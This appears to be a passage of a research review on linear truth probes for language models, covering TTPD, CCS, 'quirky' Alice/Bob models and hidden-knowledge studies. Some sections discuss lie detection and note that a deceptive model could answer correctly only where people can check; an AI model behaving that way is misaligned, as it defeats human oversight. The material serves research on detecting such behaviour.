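Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe all these patterns with two vectors. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation of a statement from dataset i as

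a = μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μᵢ is the dataset's average activation, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a polarity-sensitive one. The product τp is 1 whenever the claim would be true with any "not" removed. The table shows the activations after subtracting μᵢ, taking t_G as (1, 0) and t_P as (0, 1).

| Statement | τ | p | τp | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
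| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Training a mass-mean probe on the affirmative statements gives the direction t_G + t_P, or (1, 1). This direction separates the two affirmative statements perfectly but gives both negated statements a score of 0. Training on all four statements gives (1, 0), which separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements.

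Negated statements on their own separate along t_G − t_P. The dot product of the affirmative and negated directions is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

This is zero when t_G and t_P have equal length, which is the perpendicular case described earlier. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two directions is −0.6 when t_P is twice as long as t_G, and 0.6 when t_G is twice as long. The relative salience of the two vectors then explains the effects of layer and model size.

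The account does not establish what t_P represents. It could be the truth of the claim before negation, the association between two names, or the likelihood of the text, since all three follow τp fairly closely. τp is also an exclusive-or of truth and polarity, the kind of combination that let "Banana" mislead CCS.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors to the model's activations by least squares. They mainly used layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, with statements on six topics, including chemical symbols, animal classes and inventors' home countries. When they left one topic out of training, t_G accurately classified that topic's statements, both plain and negated. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on the plain statements but misclassified nearly all the negated ones.

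They also tested how many directions are needed to represent truth. Within each dataset, they averaged the activations for true and false statements separately, to remove variation unrelated to truth, and applied PCA to the averages. With affirmative statements alone, the first component accounted for about 60% of the variance. With negated statements added, it took two components to pass 60%, and these were close to t_G and t_P (cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93). Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third component of similar size. The two-direction pattern also appeared in Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLaMA2-13B-chat and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

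After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the training activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements, so the two directions do not contain all the information that distinguishes them. But a direction fitted to the remaining information in plain and negated statements did not transfer, which suggests that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth. Adding "and" statements to the training data restored transfer to both "and" and "or" statements, so these forms share some further structure.

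### A probe that allows for polarity

Bürger and colleagues turned the account into a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It has four steps:

1. Estimate t_G from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Use logistic regression to find another direction that separates affirmative from negated statements.
3. Project each activation onto both directions, and multiply the projection onto t_G by the square root of the number of tokens, because these projections shrink as statements get longer.
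4. Fit logistic regression to the resulting two numbers.

The polarity direction lets the cut-off between true and false differ for negated statements. The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, with standard deviations across training runs.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9 ± 0.3 | 94.5 ± 0.7 | 82.3 ± 5.6 |
| "And" and "or" statements | 75.1 ± 0.4 | 70.2 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 3.6 |
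| Replies in role-play | 95 ± 2 | 79 ± 8 | 73 ± 12 |

In the role-play test, the model wrote replies for characters such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The lead author sorted 208 replies by hand, and the figures cover only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. TTPD's large lead on this test may come as much from its cut-off as from its direction, since it is the only one of the three methods that corrects for length.

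The direction itself is hardly new. Let d_A and d_N be the differences of means for affirmative and negated statements. If all the datasets are the same size and half the statements in each are true, least squares gives t_G = ¼(d_A + d_N). The mass-mean direction for the pooled data is ½(d_A + d_N), which points the same way.

This fits Bao and colleagues' results with TTPD on Llama-3.1-8B. Its scores on yes-or-no questions about a passage had much the same distribution and calibration as a mass-mean probe's, so they left TTPD out of their main comparisons. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, however, found a difference when they used the directions to shift activations. TTPD's effect on the correct words, relative to unrelated words, was 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the difference of means. Since the two directions are the same on balanced data, the gap probably comes from how the probes were fitted.

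Bao and colleagues also argue that the gap between the affirmative and general directions closes as models improve, because their probes transferred from affirmative to negated statements on more topics in more capable models. But they counted any result better than chance as a success. In the two-direction account, a mass-mean probe beats chance roughly whenever t_G is longer than t_P, so the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, could still be nearly as long as t_G.

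### Logical form and kind of task

A sentence with "and" or "or" is a harder test than a negated one, because the model has to evaluate the truth of two claims and combine the results. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single claims, plain and negated, and tested them on pairs of plain claims joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four types of probe beat chance on every topic. They did better with "and" than with "or" on animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. The pairs reused facts from the training data, so the experiment tested only whether the probes generalized to a new logical form, not to new facts.

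TTPD reached 75% on such statements, which is better than chance but far below its 94% on new topics. CCS may transfer even less well. The forum post *ccs on compound sentences* reports about 500 evaluations with Llama 2 70B on compound sentences made from TruthfulQA answers. Probes fitted on simple sentences were unlikely to keep their performance on compound ones, and vice versa. These are early results from one model, but they cast doubt on the proposal by Burns and colleagues to determine a CCS probe's sign from "and" and "or" sentences, because the proposal depends on this kind of transfer.

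Ying and colleagues point out that such failures don't show that the model lacks a general truth direction, because one may exist that the probe didn't find. Even when a probe transfers well, the model may also have other directions specific to one kind of statement.

Bao and colleagues tested a bigger change of form, questions followed by answers. They applied the probes they had trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B to MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, which asks for short answers. The probes distinguished right from wrong answers on both. On MMLU they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself, possibly because a model of this size gets many MMLU questions wrong, so the labels there are a poorer match for what it represents as true.

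To see how useful this was, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept those that a support vector machine probe classified as true. This raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. Based on their figures, the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the incorrect ones. It was a weak filter, but its training data contained no questions.

### What should context change?

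The truth of a sentence often depends on the text before it. "The bridge opened in 1932" has no definite truth value until the text identifies the bridge. Earlier text can also supply evidence that should change a reader's judgement, but irrelevant text should not affect it. A false passage is a harder case, because the right response depends on whether the probe should report what the passage supports or what the model represents as true of the world.

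Bao and colleagues tested how false text affects the probes by putting five worked examples before each MMLU question. Giving wrong answers in the last three examples had almost no effect on the probes, which still judged the final answer. A truth probe should behave this way, since the examples had no bearing on the question.

They then used tasks in which the prompt supplied a passage, including science questions and summaries of news articles. Probes trained on simple facts generally worked on these tasks too. This is limited evidence that the probes respond to the passage, because when a science passage agrees with what the model has already learned, a probe that reflects only that knowledge will also pick the right answer.

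The experiments in *How Context Shapes Truth* include passages that contradict a model's stored knowledge. They use four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each claim, the prompt tells the model either to support it or to refute it, with or without a relevant passage. One of the two responses is true and the other false, and subtracting their activations gives a "truth vector" for that claim. The paper measures how much the passage rotates and lengthens this vector.

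In early layers, the vectors with and without the passage were almost perpendicular. They came closest around layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller ones, but never fully matched. After that, the angle mostly levelled off, though it sometimes grew again, including for passages that contradicted stored knowledge. Those passages turned the vector further than passages that agreed with stored knowledge.

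Context also tended to lengthen the vector, especially in the middle layers. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the increase was statistically significant on seven of eight datasets, but Mistral-Nemo's vectors shrank on some of them.

In Llama's last layer, passages that contradicted stored knowledge turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text, such as random characters or shuffled passages, did. In the two smaller models, relevance affected the vector's length more than its angle. On descriptions of companies in a legal dataset, however, irrelevant text turned Llama's vector further than the relevant passage did.

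Despite the term "truth vector", these measurements don't depend on which claims are true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a claim would reverse its vector both with and without the passage, leaving the angle and the lengths unchanged, so random labels would give the same results. The measurements describe how a passage affects the difference between supporting a claim and refuting it, which may not be the direction that separates true statements from false ones.

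Other effects of context are harder to justify as sensible interpretation of the text. Poulis and colleagues found that a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct significantly changed both the geometry of truth directions and how well probes transferred. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations that ended in a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding the same key phrase to the end of every conversation significantly improved transfer.

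A truth representation therefore has to be sensitive to context, because one that ignored all earlier text couldn't track the truth of most ordinary sentences. But it shouldn't change in response to context that doesn't affect whether the statement is true. For example, an instruction to check a statement doesn't make it more or less true, and a lie remains a lie when more conversation follows it.

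### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with a single cut-off classifies every input as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that a model may have no basis for either label. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's stored knowledge gives it enough support, false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support, and "neither" otherwise. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model with no stored knowledge of Bissau would have no basis for classifying it as false. Training a probe to label it false would then fit the probe to the researcher's knowledge rather than the model's.

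A score near 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe's direction is uninformative for that statement.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained three linear probes, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as the city of Staakess. A further step converts the three probes' scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Their method, sAwMIL, also searches the whole sentence for the tokens that carry the signal, because a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until its last word.

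The mass-mean probe often mislabelled the invented statements, and it also gave confident scores to tokens such as "the" and "city", before the sentence was complete enough to be true or false. Taking the highest score across all tokens substantially lowered its performance, while sAwMIL's held steady. But on the last token alone, a simpler probe with all three classes did about as well as sAwMIL, so much of the improvement there came from adding the third class.

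They also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites, and concluded that models do not represent truth and falsehood on a single axis. But the design of the probes could produce this result even if truth and falsehood were exact opposites. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3), where the second coordinate measures unfamiliarity. The difference between the true statements and the average of the other two groups is (1.5, −1.5), and the same calculation for the false statements gives (−1.5, −1.5). These two directions are perpendicular because both also point away from the invented statements.

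*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* offers some evidence that familiarity matters. It compares statements about unknown entities with claims from well-known fiction, which are also neither true nor false about the real world. The statements about unknown entities shifted a truth probe's boundary more, particularly for word definitions, while the fictional claims clustered more coherently. A third class made up only of invented names may therefore teach a probe to recognise unfamiliar words, which is useful but different from recognising that a statement has no truth value.

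### True or commonly believed

Negation separates truth from likelihood because it affects them differently. It cannot separate truth from common belief, since people who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it is not. Joining simple facts with "and" or "or" doesn't help either, because people who accept the parts will accept the true combinations. Invented towns don't help because they have no true location and nobody has a belief about where they are.

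A direction that tracks whether most people believe a statement could therefore match a truth direction on all of these tests. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this about their own data. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. They leave open how such probes would perform on a system that knew more than people do, where accepted beliefs and facts could differ.

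## Tests in which knowledge, output and human labels disagree

On most test questions, the truth matches both common belief and the model's own answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of a benchmark right and 98% of the human labels are correct. A probe that merely recovers the model's answer will be correct about 90% of the time, so it will look like a good truth probe. Measured against the labels, a probe that predicts what the labellers would say scores 100%, while one that tracks truth perfectly scores only 98%, because it disagrees with the wrong labels. Accuracy on such a benchmark can't show whether a probe follows the truth, the labellers' beliefs or the model's answer. To find out, researchers need to identify questions on which these three differ.

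In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to produce such disagreements by putting false answers before each task, but this clearly lowered the output accuracy of only one of five models. Training the disagreement into the model is more dependable.

### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models on two-answer questions that mention either Alice or Bob. The models learn to answer correctly when the name is Alice and to make a systematic error when it is Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 34 = 56 and rejects 12 + 34 = 46. In questions about capitals, he takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital. Fine-tuning eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 datasets produced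 96 "quirky" models.

A probe fitted only on Alice's questions could learn to detect either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two agree there. They differ on Bob's questions, so testing the probe on those shows which one it learned. In the most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers and the model is unreliable on the rest.

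They report how much of the gap between two reference scores each probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts. In the hardest test, the ceiling averages 0.87 and the floor 0.53, so an AUROC of 0.70 recovers half of the gap. The table gives averages over models and datasets.

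| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | All questions to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 | – |
| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.69 | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.73 | 0.60 | – |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 | – |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 | – |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| PCA on pair differences | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

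Every method recovered a good part of the gap when fitted on Alice's questions, so the probes did not simply follow the output. Information about correctness was also nearly intact in Bob's contexts, where a probe trained on correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's.

CCS and PCA use contrast pairs, so it is fair to compare them with the two labelled methods that also do, both of which performed much better. The difference of means performed similarly to logistic regression and better than linear discriminant analysis, which applies the covariance correction. This fits the earlier argument that the correction can hurt performance when the test data differ from the training data.

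The last column shows the most damaging result for CCS. When Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS on all the questions, including Bob's, its share fell from 0.54 to 0.15, even though they used correct labels to set the sign. A method without labels should have an advantage on hard questions, because it can use them for fitting even though nobody knows the answers, but they conclude that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised.

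One advantage of CCS and PCA was that their accuracy on Alice's easy questions predicted their accuracy on Bob's hard ones well, whereas supervised probes that did equally well on Alice's questions could differ widely on Bob's. In later layers, supervised probes sometimes followed the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose advantage over chance on the training questions was at least 95% of the best layer's. All the figures in the table depend on this rule.

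The wording of the questions mattered too. On Mistral 7B, replacing the single template with a mixture of at least ten reduced the share recovered by CCS from 0.67 to −0.01, and by PCA from 0.59 to 0.06. Logistic regression and the difference of means, used without contrast pairs, scored 0.70 and 0.74 with the mixture, no worse than before. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct raised CCS to 0.52 and PCA to 0.64.

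Mallen and colleagues also used the probes to detect anomalies. They fitted a Gaussian to the probe scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores for a new question lay from it. With CCS scores, the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the difference of means and 0.95 for logistic regression on contrast pairs. It worked less well on questions about capitals and authors, where fine-tuning had changed the models' answers little, which suggests that it wasn't reacting only to Bob's name. The detector can flag a suspicious answer without any examples of wrong ones, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

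### Erring on cue is not the same as lying

The wrong answers in these experiments are not clearly lies. In four of the 12 datasets, the prompt asks what the named person thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a city is a capital, so a model that has learned Bob's errors is answering the question correctly. The experiments are strong evidence that a probe can track the facts when the output follows a different rule, but they don't involve a model trying to mislead anyone.

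The models also seem to represent Bob's wrong answers in contexts where they don't give those answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's labels and applied them in Alice's contexts, the probes did not simply switch to the models' correct output. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' worry about simulated beliefs, because the answers a labelled probe finds depend on whose labels it was trained on.

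The set-up also assumes that the model uses a truth-tracking process on easy questions, which a probe can learn to recognise. A deceptive model might instead use a single process that gives right answers wherever people can check and wrong ones elsewhere. Mallen and colleagues point out that their experiments do not cover this case. Results on lies are less encouraging so far, since the mass-mean probe that Moustafa and colleagues tested on them did worse than chance.

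### Harder data for ordinary models

Canavan and colleagues made the data harder and used versions of Llama 3.1 without further training. They compared CCS and PCA with prompting and with an "easy-to-hard" probe, which they trained on labelled number comparisons and then applied to the harder task. This probe minimised a classification loss, so the comparison doesn't include mass-mean probing.

The first challenge Canavan and colleagues set was a distracting feature. The LIAR and online-comment datasets contain such features naturally, and the team added others to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a correct solution, an incorrect one, and a statement that the first one shown was better. In one version, the prompt also mentioned a professor whose answer matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In other versions, one solution had extra punctuation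 or used a different tense.

The professor's opinion reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by no more than 5 points, and tense by no more than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that an expert's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Cluster normalisation had helped CCS in a similar test on Mistral-7B, but it did not appreciably help CCS or PCA here.

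The second challenge was imbalanced training data. CCS and PCA both subtract the group means, so they were expected to do worse when all the training solutions to the mathematics problems were correct, and they did significantly worse. For the same reason, they should fail when all the solutions are wrong, but they did as well as with balanced data, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. This may be because an 8-billion-parameter model represents some wrong solutions as correct, so its representation of truth still varies within the group.

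They also tested imbalance on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which had learned only from number comparisons, had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In the 8-billion-parameter version it reached 0.67, whereas CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

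These figures may overstate how well the probe recognises malware. A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but none of the commands in the malicious sequences, and a probe could use that difference instead.

For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. They measured this with

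relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for mathematics and X is an equal mixture of both kinds. If the mathematics scores are 1 and −1 and every political claim scores 0, the variances are 1 and ½, so relative confidence is 1. If the political scores are also 1 and −1, it is 0.5. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS showed a different failure, because its scores separated the mathematics from the politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of such different texts is unrealistic.

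The researchers used labels to set the sign of each unsupervised probe, and they used the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics problems. Both choices help CCS, so it would probably do worse for someone with no labels.

Two remedies helped only partly, and neither worked reliably on all the challenges. The first trained a probe on both the CCS loss and labelled easy examples, in the hope that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. The second combined many random directions or principal components. The principal components had helped on LIAR. When the prompt included a professor's opinion, rescaling the directions to have equal influence made accuracy worse.

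Such failures can go unnoticed. A CCS probe that follows a professor's opinion still gives confident, consistent scores, and unsupervised methods are most needed where there are no known answers to check those scores against.

### What polarity-aware CCS measures

Sadiekh and colleagues' polarity-aware version of CCS compares safe statements with harmful counterparts. It uses an ordinary CCS probe and adds two measures calculated from the probe's scores.

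Let s⁺ and s⁻ be a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", followed by "Yes" and "No". Let h⁺ and h⁻ be its harmful counterpart, such as a claim that women are too emotional to lead, followed by the same words. The measures are

polar consistency = ±½ {[p(s⁺) − p(h⁻)]² + [p(s⁻) − p(h⁺)]²}

contradiction index = p(s⁺)p(h⁺) + p(s⁻)p(h⁻)

Polar consistency is positive if both answer words favour the same statement, meaning that p(s⁺) − p(h⁺) and p(h⁻) − p(s⁻) have the same sign. Otherwise it is negative. Despite its name, the best value is a small positive one, because the squared terms measure mismatch. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Sadiekh and colleagues give these examples:

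| Case | p(s⁺) | p(s⁻) | p(h⁺) | p(h⁻) | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The first two rows show that the measures don't identify which statement the model favours. CCS doesn't determine a probe's sign, and reversing the sign turns a pattern like the first into one like the second, so a "harmful" preference may only reflect an arbitrary sign. The measures also need to be reported with accuracy, because a probe that scores every text 0.5 has a polar consistency of 0, which looks perfect, and a contradiction index of 0.5.

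In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Instruction-tuned versions generally did better and had lower contradiction indices. In the larger models, the layers that reached 75% accuracy had a median contradiction index of 0.41, only slightly below the 0.5 that a probe would get by always outputting 0.5. So even in these layers, many of the scores must have been far from the clear pattern in the first row.

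Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the scores as estimates of what the model believes to be true, but their data test for harmful content. Most people would usually accept the safe statements in these pairs as true, so truth, social acceptability and a pleasant tone could all produce the same scores. Separating these explanations would require statements that are offensive but true, or pleasant but false.

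### Do hidden states hold more than the output?

The original case for CCS was that a model may represent an answer that its output does not reveal. The size of this gap depends heavily on how researchers read the output, as two versions of the same work show. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported large gains from activations in *Correctness Is a Direction*. The later version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, described earlier, found that the output usually did better.

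For each of 50 labelled questions, Armstrong and colleagues took the last-token activation for the question with its correct answer and subtracted the average activation for the same question with wrong answers. They averaged the 50 differences to get a direction. For a new question, they projected the activation for each possible answer onto this direction and chose the answer with the highest score. A logistic regression probe trained on the same examples came within 2.1 points of this method's accuracy.

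The method depended on subtracting the activations for wrong answers. Subtracting the activation for a question with no answer instead gave a direction that mostly detected that some answer was present. On science questions in Gemma-2-2B, that direction got 28% right, compared with 67% for the direction based on wrong answers.

The first version compared these choices with the average log probability per token that the model assigned to each answer. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48% by this measure and 80% with the direction. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 29% and 80%. These gains are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they appear, because the baseline was weak. An answer's probability depends partly on how natural its wording is, and the options never appear side by side in the model's input.

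The later version tested the output more fairly by labelling the options with letters. This change alone reversed the result on ordinary knowledge, but not on TruthfulQA. Most of the apparent hidden knowledge had come from a poor method of reading the output, hence the "mostly not" in the title.

The advantage on TruthfulQA also depended on labels from TruthfulQA. In the first version, a direction fitted on science questions improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in three small models, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction fitted on TruthfulQA itself. The TruthfulQA direction might therefore reflect what correct answers in that benchmark look like. In the later version, the TruthfulQA direction also worked on plain true-or-false statements, which is evidence against this explanation. But someone looking for a misconception that nobody has noticed would have no labelled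 examples of it to fit a direction on.

The method did not help with free-form answers either. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the science direction to choose one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% from using the model's most likely answer. A perfect choice among the five would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference between long written answers and the short options used to fit the direction.

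*The Confidence Manifold* found a similar pattern in 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Probes clearly beat output-based measures on TruthfulQA but only tied with them on standard questions. Among methods that used labels, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA, depending on the model, and the difference of means had 0.72 to 0.91. Features found without labels reached only 0.51 to 0.62. CCS was one of the unsupervised baselines, but that last range covers several methods and is not a score for CCS alone.

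In GPT-2, a classifier that compared an activation with the two class averages scored 0.69 with only 25 labels, about 90% of its score with all the data. Probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66, close to chance. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

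A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting how hard the question is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with predictions from features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Models answered 62% of questions correctly in the easiest category and 20% in the hardest, so category alone helped predict correctness. Activations improved this prediction by 2.4 points overall, which is within the noise, and made it 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. They helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse or make up an answer. The paper explains that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must reflect that, but they need not represent whether its answer is correct.

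In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), activations added a little information to a predictor that already used the output. On multiple-choice questions, including them raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a knowledge base, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004, but the predictor was already close to perfect there.

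By contrast, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model fitted on activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, particularly for less common statistics. This held for language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. Training on other statistics could make estimates from activations more accurate than the written answers even for a statistic with no labelled examples.

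These results do not necessarily conflict with those on multiple-choice questions. Writing an exact figure is harder than choosing among lettered options, so the written answer may be a poor guide to what the language model represents. A linear model can also estimate a region's unemployment rate by combining other information, such as how rich or urban the region is. That estimate could be better than the language model's answer even if the language model never represented the rate itself.
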